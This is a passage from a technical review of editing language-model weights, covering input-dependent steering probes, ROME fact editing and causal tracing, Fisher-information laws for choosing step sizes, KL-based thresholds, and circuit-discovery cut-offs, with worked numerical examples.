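Sun and colleagues begin with one steering vector per layer and let each component's weights decide where it applies. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, let the steering direction itself vary with the input. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations x and scores how strongly a concept is present:

f(x) = xᵀPx + p·x + c, where P is a symmetric matrix.

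The score rises fastest along its gradient, 2Px + p, which depends on x. Adding α times the gradient to x gives (I + 2αP)x + αp. If a linear layer with matrix W and bias d produced x, replacing W with (I + 2αP)W and d with (I + 2αP)d + αp gives the same result. The edited model then needs no extra computation.

Suppose a probe on a single activation x is f(x) = 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2. Adding α = 0.25 times its gradient, 4 − 2x, gives a steered activation of 0.5x + 1. This moves 0 up to 1 and 4 down to 3, and leaves 2 unchanged. A constant steering vector would move all three in the same direction. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth probes, only those with no powers above the square give a steered activation that is a linear function of x plus a constant.

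If P is built from a single direction, P = v̂v̂ᵀ, the change to the matrix is 2αv̂v̂ᵀW. This has the same form as the edit by Sun and colleagues, plus a shift in the bias. Zhu and Khalili's smallest probe uses two directions, so its weight change can have rank two.

They tested this probe on one attention head of Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4o to judge the model's answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. All figures are averages over five runs.

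| Steering direction | True answers | True × informative | Cross-entropy on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the input | 41.6% | 20.4% | 2.41 |
| Same probe, fixed at its average direction | 38.6% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Fixed, from a linear probe | 38.1% | 13.3% | 2.13 |
| Fixed, from the difference between averages | 39.5% | 18.8% | 2.17 |

The second row isolates the effect of the input by using the same trained probe but applying the average of its directions everywhere. This removes nearly all of the probe's advantage over the linear probe. In the weights, applying the average amounts to editing only the bias instead of the matrix. However, the fixed direction from averages comes within 1.6 points of the best combined score, so the more elaborate edit helps little in practice.

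The side effects are harder to judge. The average KL divergence from the original model was only 0.006 nats, and Zhu and Khalili conclude that steering did not materially change the model's predictions. But cross-entropy was 0.28 higher than with the linear probe, whose divergence was almost the same. The two measures can disagree because cross-entropy depends on the word that actually came next, while KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities. Still, such a large gap is odd when both divergences are so small, and the unedited model's cross-entropy would help explain it.

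Not every activation edit has an exact equivalent in the weights. A transformer block adds its output F(x) to the running total x that it receives. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that editing the weights inside the block changes only F(x), while steering after the block acts on the sum x + F(x). No weight matrix multiplies x on its way past the block, so Zhu and Khalili can't fold an input-dependent direction into the weights there.

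### Rank-one fact editing

Fact editing uses the same kind of matrix change for a narrower purpose. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, rewrites one fact at a time, so that a model completes "Paris is located in" with "Italy", for example. It treats a feedforward layer's second matrix W as a memory. The activations k that represent the subject are the key, and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under it. To store a new value u under the same key, the edit is

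ΔW = (u − Wk)aᵀ / (a·k).

Multiplying W + ΔW by k gives u exactly for any read direction a, provided that a·k isn't zero. The choice of a changes how much the edit affects other subjects. Suppose that Paris has the key (1, 0) and Marseille has the key (0.8, 0.6). If a = (1, 0), the edit affects Marseille 80% as much as Paris. If a = (1, −4/3), it doesn't affect Marseille at all, but it affects a subject with the key (0, 1) more than Paris. ROME uses statistics on the keys of many subjects to find a direction that most of them barely activate.

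Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer answer, then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers that restored it presumably carry the fact. On average these were early to middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers.

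### Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is computed

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and using ROME to overwrite each of them at nine different layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

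Part of the explanation could be that ROME rarely failed. It achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success and with other editing methods, whose success varied more. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation, in a test that used the same noisy prompts as causal tracing.

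Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Suppose layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "France". An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 to the logit of "Italy" changes the answer, but layer 17 still adds its 4. The edit shows that layer 6 can control this output, but not that it held the original fact. The same applies to every direction in this section. For example, adding a task vector may change a behaviour through weights that the base model never used for it.

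Causal tracing is still useful. Hase and colleagues argue that it shows where information passes through the network on its way to the output, which is a different question from where to edit. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The evidence from Hase and colleagues comes from short factual prompts in two models of up to six billion parameters, so other kinds of behaviour may be easier to locate by editing.

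Kasliwal and colleagues later claimed this for refusals. They ranked feedforward channels by their estimated effect on refusing and applied the contrastive edit to the highest-ranked channels. They then repeated the edit on the lowest-ranked channels, with the same strength and amount of data. The table shows their results averaged over the five categories. Each cell gives refusals of harmful requests, then of harmless ones.

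| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 1.2% | 22.6% / 0.4% |
| Highest-ranked | 65.0% / 5.6% | 69.0% / 5.6% |
| Lowest-ranked | 44.7% / 1.3% | 65.4% / 8.2% |
| All | 65.0% / 8.3% | 65.9% / 5.2% |

Kasliwal and colleagues take the Llama results as confirmation that their ranking finds the channels that cause refusals. On Gemma, however, editing the lowest-ranked channels worked almost as well as editing the highest-ranked ones, though it caused more refusals of harmless requests. Even on Llama, editing the lowest-ranked channels increased refusals about half as much as editing the highest-ranked ones, at a strength chosen to suit the highest-ranked ones. The ranking may well help to pick a cleaner edit on some models. But an investigator who edited only the lowest-ranked channels on Gemma would have seen refusals nearly triple, and could have concluded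 that they had found the mechanism.

The same caution applies to how Sun and colleagues interpret their edits. Their best settings for truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed feedforward neurons in many layers. They conclude that the two behaviours reside in different kinds of component. The pattern shows which components write along the steering vector and where editing them is effective. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that equally strong edits to other components fail.

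An edit can also stay in the weights after it has stopped working. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote steering directions into models' weights and then trained the models further. In some runs the original behaviour largely came back, even though training had undone only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but nearly all of that change was away from the original values. Finding an edit intact in the weights is therefore no evidence that it still controls the output, and anyone who trains an edited model further has to measure its behaviour again.

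## Choosing how far to move the weights

After finding a direction, an investigator must still choose the step size δ. Researchers have mostly done this by trial and error, as Ilharco and colleagues did with λ. For small steps, two formulas estimate the change in the output from quantities measured at the original weights, so an investigator can choose δ with less guesswork.

### Two laws for small steps

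The first formula is for the divergence from a separate reference output r. Let R(δ) = KL(r‖f(x, W + δv)). For a small step,

R(δ) ≈ R(0) + δ (v · ∇R),

where ∇R is the gradient with respect to the weights at W. The change is proportional to δ, so a step half as long has half the effect, and a step in the opposite direction has the opposite effect. For a model that outputs probabilities, the slope v · ∇R equals Σ(pᵢ − rᵢ)zᵢ′, where pᵢ is the original probability of answer i and zᵢ′ is the rate at which its logit rises along v. It is negative when the step mostly raises the logits of answers that the reference favours more than the model does.

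The other formula is for the divergence from the original output, K(δ) = KL(f(x, W)‖f(x, W + δv)). As noted earlier, its slope is zero at δ = 0. (Probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change cancel.) The size of a small change therefore depends on the second derivative, which is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change, weighted by the probabilities themselves, and this is what the Fisher information F measures along v:

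K(δ) ≈ ½ δ² vᵀFv, where vᵀFv = Σ pᵢ (v · ∇ ln pᵢ)².

Doubling the step quadruples this divergence, and reversing its direction leaves the divergence unchanged. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives the formula's error as third order in the step, so the relative error shrinks roughly in proportion to δ.

The two laws explain why a small step can clearly move the output towards or away from the reference while barely changing it overall. Cutting δ to a tenth reduces the movement towards the reference to about a tenth, but reduces the divergence from the original output to about a hundredth. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) describes the same contrast within a single output. The gap between the logits of the two most likely words shifts in proportion to the disturbance, while KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance.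 The share of positions where the most likely word changes therefore grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

F has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 31 million parameters gives it almost 10¹⁵ entries. An investigator who already has a direction v needs only the number vᵀFv. In Felicio's version of the law, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes, with each logit weighted by its original probability. The investigator can therefore take one tiny step along v, record the change in each logit and compute this variance.

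*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why first derivatives are enough. Its derivation concerns changes to a model's input, but the same algebra applies to weights. The term containing the network's curvature is multiplied by the gradient of the divergence with respect to the output, and that gradient is zero when the comparison is with the original output. The gradient usually isn't zero when the comparison is with a separate reference, so a second-order correction to R(δ) has to include the network's curvature. This makes longer steps towards a reference harder to predict.

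### A model with two weights

A very small model is enough to check both laws by hand. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability

p = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and its weights are (2, 1). On input A = (1, 0) the probability is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, and on input B = (0, 1) it is sigmoid(1) = 0.731. Let B's output be the reference for A. At the start, A's KL divergence from the reference is

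0.731 ln(0.731/0.881) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.119) = 0.0826 nats.

For input A, the slope of this divergence with respect to w₁ is p − r = 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150. The slope is positive, so lowering w₁ should bring the output for A closer to the reference. The Fisher information for w₁ on this input is p(1 − p) = 0.105. The table compares the estimates with the exact values as w₁ falls by δ.

| δ | KL from reference | Linear estimate | KL from original | Quadratic estimate |
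|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0811 | 0.0811 | 0.0000053 | 0.0000052 |
| 0.1 | 0.0682 | 0.0676 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 |
| 0.5 | 0.0226 | 0.0077 | 0.0149 | 0.0131 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0671 | 0.0671 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.1109 | −0.2169 | 0.3278 | 0.2100 |

At δ = 0.01, A's divergence from the reference falls by 0.0015 nats, which is about 280 times its divergence from the original output. At δ = 0.5, the divergence from the reference falls from 0.0826 to 0.0226 nats, compared with a linear estimate of 0.0077 for the final value. A's divergence from its original output is then 0.0149 nats, compared with an estimate of 0.0131. B's output doesn't change at any step size because B multiplies w₁ by zero.

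The linear estimate is always too low here, and the shortfall is exactly A's divergence from its original output. At δ = 0.5, for example, 0.0226 − 0.0077 = 0.0149. This holds for any model whose logits are a linear function of its weights. In a deep network the logits are a nonlinear function of the weights, so the shortfall also depends on that function's curvature and can be positive or negative.

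At δ = 1, A's output matches the reference. Larger steps overshoot it, and at δ = 2 the output is further from the reference than before the edit (0.1109 against 0.0826). Someone who tried only δ = 2 would probably conclude that the direction leads away from the reference, although every step shorter than 1 moves the output towards it.

### Fixing the divergence and finding the distance

The quadratic law also works in reverse. Instead of choosing a step and measuring the divergence, an investigator can choose the largest acceptable divergence ε and find the distance at which each direction reaches it:

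δ ≈ √(2ε / vᵀFv).

With ε = 0.01 nats, the formula limits the change in w₁ to 0.436 in either direction on input A. The exact limits are 0.414 downwards and 0.463 upwards. On input B, w₁ has no limit. If a direction has 100 times as much Fisher information, its limit is a tenth as large.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the distance directly, without the approximation. Starting from a trained network, they pick a direction and use binary search to find how far the weights can move before the average KL divergence from the original outputs reaches a limit. The points within that distance in every direction form what they call a KL neighbourhood. The divergence also stays below the limit along the straight line from the trained network to any point in the neighbourhood.

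They wanted to estimate how likely randomly chosen starting weights are to behave like a trained model. For the language model Pythia 31M, they limited the divergence to 0.01 nats, which may or may not be a sensible threshold for importance, and measured it on 20 texts with 10,926 tokens in total. They estimated the probability at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The same search is useful for testing a single direction, because it finds the longest step that stays within a chosen limit.

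Scherlis and Belrose could have limited the loss instead of the KL divergence. They prefer KL for several reasons:

- It measures how differently the new network behaves and needs no correct answers.
- It is a much stricter condition on behaviour.
- It is zero at the trained weights and can't go lower. Loss can fall as the weights move, unless training has reached an exact minimum.
- Its second derivative there is the Fisher information, which is closely related to the curvature of the loss.

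If the divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, a limit 100 times lower makes every distance ten times shorter. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit for Pythia, the size of the neighbourhood changed roughly as it would under this rule. They found a similar pattern in an image classifier for limits between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats.

Some directions never reach the limit, however far the weights move. Several pixels are never used in the handwritten digit images that Scherlis and Belrose tested on, so the weights connected to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's output on those images. An infinite distance therefore means only that the direction has no effect on the inputs tested.

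Random directions, by contrast, reach the limit quickly, because each one contains a little of every sensitive direction. Suppose half of a large network's independent directions reach the limit at a distance of 1 and the other half at 100. A typical random direction then reaches it at about 1.4. A direction that an investigator has found may allow a far longer step than a random one, so the distance that is safe for random noise is little help in choosing how far to move along the found direction.

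A binary search can also wrongly settle on a later crossing if the divergence rises above the limit, falls back below it and rises above it again. This can't happen in the two-weight model, but for a deep network it is worth checking a few points between zero and the distance found.

### When local estimates fail

The quadratic law holds surprisingly far in real language models. Felicio added random noise to all the weights and compared the measured KL divergence with the estimate from the Fisher information. Between 0.001 and 0.05 nats, the estimate was at most 11% off in 126 tests across 15 combinations of model and text. Below 0.25 nats, it was at most 15% off. Beyond 2 nats, the measured divergence was typically 1.4 times the estimate.

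Random noise is a favourable case, though, because it spreads over all directions and their individual errors tend to average out. Along a single chosen direction, the estimate can become inaccurate at much smaller steps. The inactive neuron in the earlier three-weight network is an extreme example, since the estimate there is zero for steps of any length.

Scherlis and Belrose ran into a related problem when measuring a neighbourhood's size. They needed to sample its long directions more often, and used the Fisher information to look for those directions. On a network with 4,810 weights, this worked hardly any better than sampling at random. A cruder version that used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix worked much better. They suspect that the directions that look flattest at the trained weights are slightly misaligned with the longest ones, but they can't explain why the diagonal version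 helps so much. Local estimates of how far the weights can move seem to be least reliable in the directions where those estimates are largest.

**Saturation.** When a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, small changes in the logits barely change the probabilities. If w₁ in the two-weight model were 7 instead of 2, the probability of "yes" on A would be 0.9991 and the Fisher information only 0.0009. The quadratic law would then give a divergence of 0.022 nats for lowering w₁ by 7. The actual divergence is 0.686 nats, about 31 times as much, because the step takes the model out of this flat region to a point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The law overestimates the divergence when a step moves the model into the flat region. With w₁ at its usual value of 2, raising it by 4 produces a divergence of 0.35 nats, less than half the estimate of 0.84.

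Words with very low probability also respond slowly to changes in the model. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) added directions to the activations of four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already in the top 2.5%. Larger shifts to other words appeared only at strengths that made the text less fluent. Although the experiment changed activations, weight edits should face the same obstacle because it comes from how logits become probabilities. If a reference output favours a word to which the model gives almost no probability, a small step may slightly lower the divergence from the reference without making the word noticeably more likely.

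**Interacting directions.** An investigator who takes two steps can't simply add their separate estimates to get the combined effect. In the two-weight model, the probability of "yes" for the input C = (1, 1) is sigmoid(3) = 0.953.

| Change to the weights | KL from C's original output |
|---|---|
| Lower w₁ by 0.5 | 0.0066 |
| Lower w₂ by 0.5 | 0.0066 |
| Lower both by 0.5 | 0.0309 |
| Lower w₁ and raise w₂ by 0.5 | 0 |

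Lowering both weights has more than twice the effect of the two separate steps added together, while opposite changes cancel. The Fisher information includes these interactions in its off-diagonal entries, and the full quadratic law gives 0.0226 for the third row and exactly zero for the fourth. An estimate using only the diagonal would give 0.0113 for both. Even the full matrix describes interactions only near the original weights, so it can't reveal, for example, that one edit activates a neuron through which a second edit takes effect.

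### What a sweep over δ shows

The practical remedy is to run the model at a range of step sizes, ideally in both directions and with each step two or three times the last, and record how far each new output diverges from the reference and from the original output. Chrisman and colleagues needed both large and small steps to find where their toy subnetworks began to affect more than one output.

A simple way to check the quadratic law is to divide the divergence from the original output by δ², which gives a constant where the law holds. In the two-weight model, this ratio should be 0.0525, half the Fisher information. The ratio is 0.0526 at δ = 0.01, 0.0595 at 0.5 and 0.0820 at 2, so the law already underestimates the divergence by about 12% at 0.5. A sudden jump in the ratio would suggest that the step had activated something new, as in the ReLU example, while a steady decline suggests saturation.

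For the divergence from the reference, the equivalent check is whether its change divided by δ stays close to v · ∇R. In the two-weight model, the size of this ratio falls from 0.149 at δ = 0.01 to 0.120 at δ = 0.5 and 0.083 at δ = 1. At δ = 2 its sign has changed, so the step overshot the reference. Comparing positive and negative steps also helps, since the linear law implies opposite changes of equal size and the quadratic law implies equal divergences.

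Shafran and Geva swept a wide range of strengths, moving activations along 64 random directions of length one at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The KL divergence closely matched its quadratic estimate. Sweeping the weights may not give the same result, because a change to the weights acts at every position in the text and may pass through more of the network.

A sweep can look quite different depending on the measure. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the likelihood a model gives to text changes smoothly as its weights move, while its success on tasks stays almost flat up to a point. The paper argues that success stays flat partly because the most likely word often doesn't change, and partly because models in this range can word their answers differently but mean the same. An investigator who measures only task accuracy may therefore see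 no effect over a range in which the output distribution is already changing, and might choose a much larger step than the experiment needs.

Steps can also be too small to be useful. In the image classifier, Scherlis and Belrose's search failed at 0.000001 nats because the computer's arithmetic was not precise enough. Steps that small can be valid in theory and still give meaningless measurements.

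### Why weight norm is a poor common scale

Steps of the same length in different directions can change a network's output by very different amounts, so equal distances can be a poor basis for comparing directions. Shafran and Geva found that a network's sensitivity to changes in activations is concentrated in typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or around 1% of those available. Directions that they computed from the difference between average activations had 90% more influence on the output than random directions of the same length. KL divergence grows with the square of this influence, so a small step along these directions produces roughly 3.6 times the divergence of an equal step along random ones.

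Comparing edits by length is even less reliable in weight space, because rescaling two layers in opposite ways changes the length of an edit without changing the function. The quadratic law suggests a better measure of length. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) writes the estimated divergence of a weight change Δ as ½‖F^(1/2)Δ‖², which is half the square of a length that gives more weight to sensitive directions. Two small edits with the same length by this measure change the output by about the same amount, even if their ordinary lengths are very different.

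Work on fact editing partly tests whether this matters in practice. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied AlphaEdit, which limits side effects partly by penalising the overall size of each change to the weights. It also uses a projection to keep edits away from directions associated with existing knowledge. They found that on Llama-3-8B the projection made little difference at its usual setting, and most of the effect came from the size penalty. Their own method has no projection and penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated Fisher information.

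On a standard set of facts, each method's score was the average of three measures: whether the edit worked, whether it carried over to rephrased questions, and whether unrelated facts stayed intact. The Fisher-based method scored 88.8 against AlphaEdit's 87.7 on Llama, 79.2 against 76.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, and 84.1 against 82.7 on Olmo-3-7B. The gains are consistent but modest, and they may partly come from the projection, which also differs between the two methods. Still, they fit the idea that it helps to know a weight's sensitivity before deciding how far to move it.

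*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to task vectors. The researchers trained a copy of a dialogue model on replies containing made-up information, then used the difference in weights to make the original model invent less. Ordinary subtraction multiplies every entry of the task vector by the same λ. Their method compares each weight's Fisher information for normal replies with its Fisher information for made-up replies, and changes the weight more if it matters mainly for the made-up ones. The edited model's replies were more faithful to their source documents but scored slightly worse on other measures. Each weight in effect gets its own step size, so the overall change no longer follows the direction of the original task vector.

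Both methods use only the diagonal of F and calculate it from the answers in a data set, not from all the answers the model could give. Researchers call this version the empirical Fisher, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate matrix from the Fisher information. For w₁ on input A, the true value is 0.105, but the empirical value is 0.014 if the data set always gives "yes" as the answer and 0.776 if it always gives "no". Each is wrong by a factor of about 7.4. The empirical version may be good enough to rank weights by importance, but an investigator who needs a step size for a given number of nats should average over the model's own probabilities.

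Even the exact Fisher information gives a common scale only for a particular set of inputs. A limit of 0.01 nats on the divergence for A alone allows any change to w₂, and the same limit for B alone allows any change to w₁. If the limit applies to the average over both inputs, the quadratic law allows a change of about 0.62 in w₁ or 0.45 in w₂. When w₁ changes by 0.62, the divergence for A is more than twice the limit, but the average is lower because the divergence for B is zero. Two edits with the same average divergence can therefore differ greatly on the inputs they affect most.

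## Setting a threshold for a meaningful change

The quadratic law helps an investigator find the step that produces a divergence of 0.01 nats, but it doesn't show whether 0.01 nats matters. That depends on how the model's behaviour changes at that divergence, for example how often it gives a different answer.

### From nats to probability

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's probabilities in two outputs. It equals the largest change in the probability of any word or group of words, so it measures how much probability an edit has moved. If an edit changes the probabilities of two words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, because 30 percentage points have moved from the first word to the second.

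Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence to put a limit on this distance:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

The KL divergence in the example is 0.226 nats, so the limit is 0.336, a little above the true distance. Scherlis and Belrose used a cut-off of 0.01 nats for Pythia 31M, at which an edit can move at most about 7 percentage points of probability. The inequality holds for both orders of the KL divergence. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and is no longer useful.

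A small KL divergence therefore guarantees that little probability has moved, but the divergence can also be large when little has moved. Suppose an edit lowers a word's probability from 1% to one in a million and scales up the other words' probabilities to compensate. KL(original‖edited) is then 0.082 nats. A divergence of that size allows a shift of up to about 20 percentage points, but this edit moved only one.

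An average over many positions can hide large local changes. A mean of 0.01 nats could come from 1 nat at 1% of positions and zero elsewhere. The average shift in probability would still be below 7 points, but the shift at the affected positions could be as high as 71 points.

Rare outputs need separate attention. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply one time in 10,000. An edit with KL(original‖edited) of 0.01 nats could raise that rate to 1.05%, about 105 times the original. Limiting KL(edited‖original) to 0.01 nats instead would still allow a rise to 0.38%. Either increase could matter far more than a shift of 7 percentage points between two harmless words.

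### When the most likely answer can change

A system that always picks the most likely answer behaves differently only if another answer overtakes it. Suppose the top answer leads the runner-up by m. To close the gap, an edit has to move at least m/2 of probability, for example by taking m/2 from the leader and giving it to the runner-up. Pinsker's inequality then gives

KL ≥ m² / 2.

An edit must change the output by at least 0.125 nats to overturn a lead of 0.5, but 0.0002 nats may be enough to overturn a lead of 0.02. The table applies both limits to a single output.

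| KL divergence (nats) | Most probability that can move | Leads that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.7 points | Above 1.4 points |
| 0.001 | 2.2 points | Above 4.5 points |
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | Above 14.1 points |
| 0.1 | 22.4 points | Above 44.7 points |
| 1 | 70.7 points | None |

The rule is nearly exact when two answers share almost all the probability, but it is too cautious when many words are plausible. If the top two words have probabilities p and q, the smallest KL(original‖edited) that produces a tie is

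p ln(2p / (p + q)) + q ln(2q / (p + q)).

Making probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 equal takes a change of 0.0002 nats, which matches the rule. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 also differ by 0.02, but making them equal takes 0.002 nats, ten times as much.

A divergence above the minimum needed to change the top answer doesn't mean that the answer changes. An edit that moves the probabilities from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.311 nats, about 15 times the minimum needed to overturn a lead of 0.2, yet it increases that lead to 0.8.

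### How small changes add up over a text

Because a language model produces text one token at a time, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each position, if the averages are taken over text generated by the original model. An edit that averages 0.01 nats per token therefore reaches 5 nats over 500 tokens. At that rate, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on the total variation distance after 200 tokens.

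At five nats, a text sampled from the original model is about 148 times as likely under that model as under the edited one, taking the geometric mean over texts. To keep the total for 500 tokens at 0.01 nats, the average per token would have to be 0.00002 nats.

Few experiments need such a strict limit, because two texts can differ in wording but give the same advice. An investigator who cares about one property of the whole text, such as whether it refuses a request, can score that property directly. The divergence between the two models' refusal rates can't exceed the divergence between their texts, and it is usually much smaller.

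### Cut-offs for removing connections

Researchers who search for circuits have to choose a cut-off, since almost every part of a network has some effect on the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, or edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a contrasting prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. ACDC changes activations instead of weights, but editing weights involves the same problem of choosing a threshold.

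Conmy and colleagues treat τ as a setting that controls the size of the circuit, and they ran the algorithm at many values. The table shows two of these values for a small model that has to choose the right parameter name when completing the documentation of a Python function. The last row is a circuit that other researchers proposed after analysing the model by hand.

| Circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Logit of right name minus wrong ones |
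|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Proposed by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The circuit with the lower threshold favors the right name, as the full model does, while the one with the higher threshold favors wrong names on average. However, the higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that closely resembles the one proposed by hand. The lower threshold is therefore better for reproducing the model's answers, but the higher one might suit someone who wants a short list of the main connections.

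The final divergence is 66 times the threshold for τ = 0.005 and 13 times the threshold for τ = 0.095, because τ limits what each removal adds and ACDC makes hundreds of removals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead states the rule as a limit on the circuit's total divergence after a removal, which would keep the final circuit's divergence below τ on the prompts used for the search. To interpret a reported threshold, readers therefore need to know whether it applies to one removal or to all of them together.

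The threshold also affected which parts Conmy and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the two-name task. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all known from earlier work, but missed the heads that work against the right answer. At τ = 0.00398, it found those heads and several that the earlier work had not reported. The network was also divided slightly differently in the two runs, so the threshold may not explain every difference. An investigator who used only the higher value could have concluded that nothing in the model opposes the right answer.

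Sometimes the exact threshold doesn't matter. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a program, so the right circuits were known. When they replaced signals with zero, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This is probably because compiled networks have no weak, partly relevant connections.

Earlier researchers accepted widely varying divergences in the circuits they found by hand. On the task of completing the year in which a war ended, Conmy and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.078 nats between the hand-found circuit and the full model. The probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones was 72% for the circuit and 84% for the full model. On the two-name task, the divergence was 0.44 nats, and the logit difference was 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the full model. The divergence of 1.1 nats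 on the documentation task is 14 times the smallest of the three. These values describe past practice and aren't evidence that any of the divergences is acceptable for another purpose.

### Target losses for pruned circuits

Another approach sets a limit on task performance instead of divergence from the original model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 or less.

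A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer, while giving each of the two answers a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69. The target is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how closely the circuit matches the full model it is supposed to explain. A circuit at 0.15 would be much less certain than a full model with a loss of 0.01 on the same task, and would do better than one with a loss of 0.3.

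Meeting the target also depends on a correction. Removing parts of the model often left it badly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled and shifted the final logits before measuring the loss. They say it's unclear whether this is justified in general. For example, a circuit that gives the right answer a logit lead of 1 has a loss of 0.313, which misses the target. If rescaling doubles the lead to 2, the loss falls to 0.127 and the same circuit meets the target.

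More seriously, the search may reach the target by building a computation that the model doesn't use. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication of the main results. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits at a given loss, but the post presents evidence that these circuits don't reflect the model's real computations. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) lists a section of the post about pruning that achieved a low loss on a nonsense task. If a search can meet the target on a nonsense task, meeting it on a sensible one is weak evidence that the circuit explains the model. A stricter target may not solve this, so the investigator needs to run the same search on a control task.

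### Loss recovered and compute recovered

The raw increase in a language model's loss is hard to interpret. Is a rise from 2.71 to 2.84 large? Researchers often answer by reporting the share of the loss recovered:

(baseline loss − edited loss) / (baseline loss − original loss),

where the baseline is a much worse model, such as one that has lost the part under study. As with faithfulness scores for circuits, a worse baseline makes every edited model look better.

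Bushnaq and colleagues report a different conversion, called pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in the original model's training when its validation loss equaled the edited model's, and give the share of the total training compute used by then. The table compares this with the share of the loss recovered, calculated here against a baseline that gives all 50,277 vocabulary entries equal probability (a loss of 10.83).

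| What stays in the model | Validation loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The two measures give very different results for the same models. Under random masks, the model recovers 98% of the loss but only 27% of the compute. Most of the improvement over uniform guessing comes early in training, when a model learns things like which words are common. Later improvements are small and take a lot of compute. The last 18% of this model's training compute lowered its loss by only 0.01, and the last 73% lowered it by 0.13.

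Compute recovered is useful because it shows how much training an edit has, in effect, undone. It is less useful for comparing models, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. If a model trains long after its loss has almost stopped falling, a small rise in loss will cancel a larger share of its compute than it would for a model that stopped earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an earlier result of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer's activations replaced by a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that rebuilds them from a small number of features. Their own result of 8% to 27% is for a much smaller model with all of its attention and feedforward layers decomposed, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

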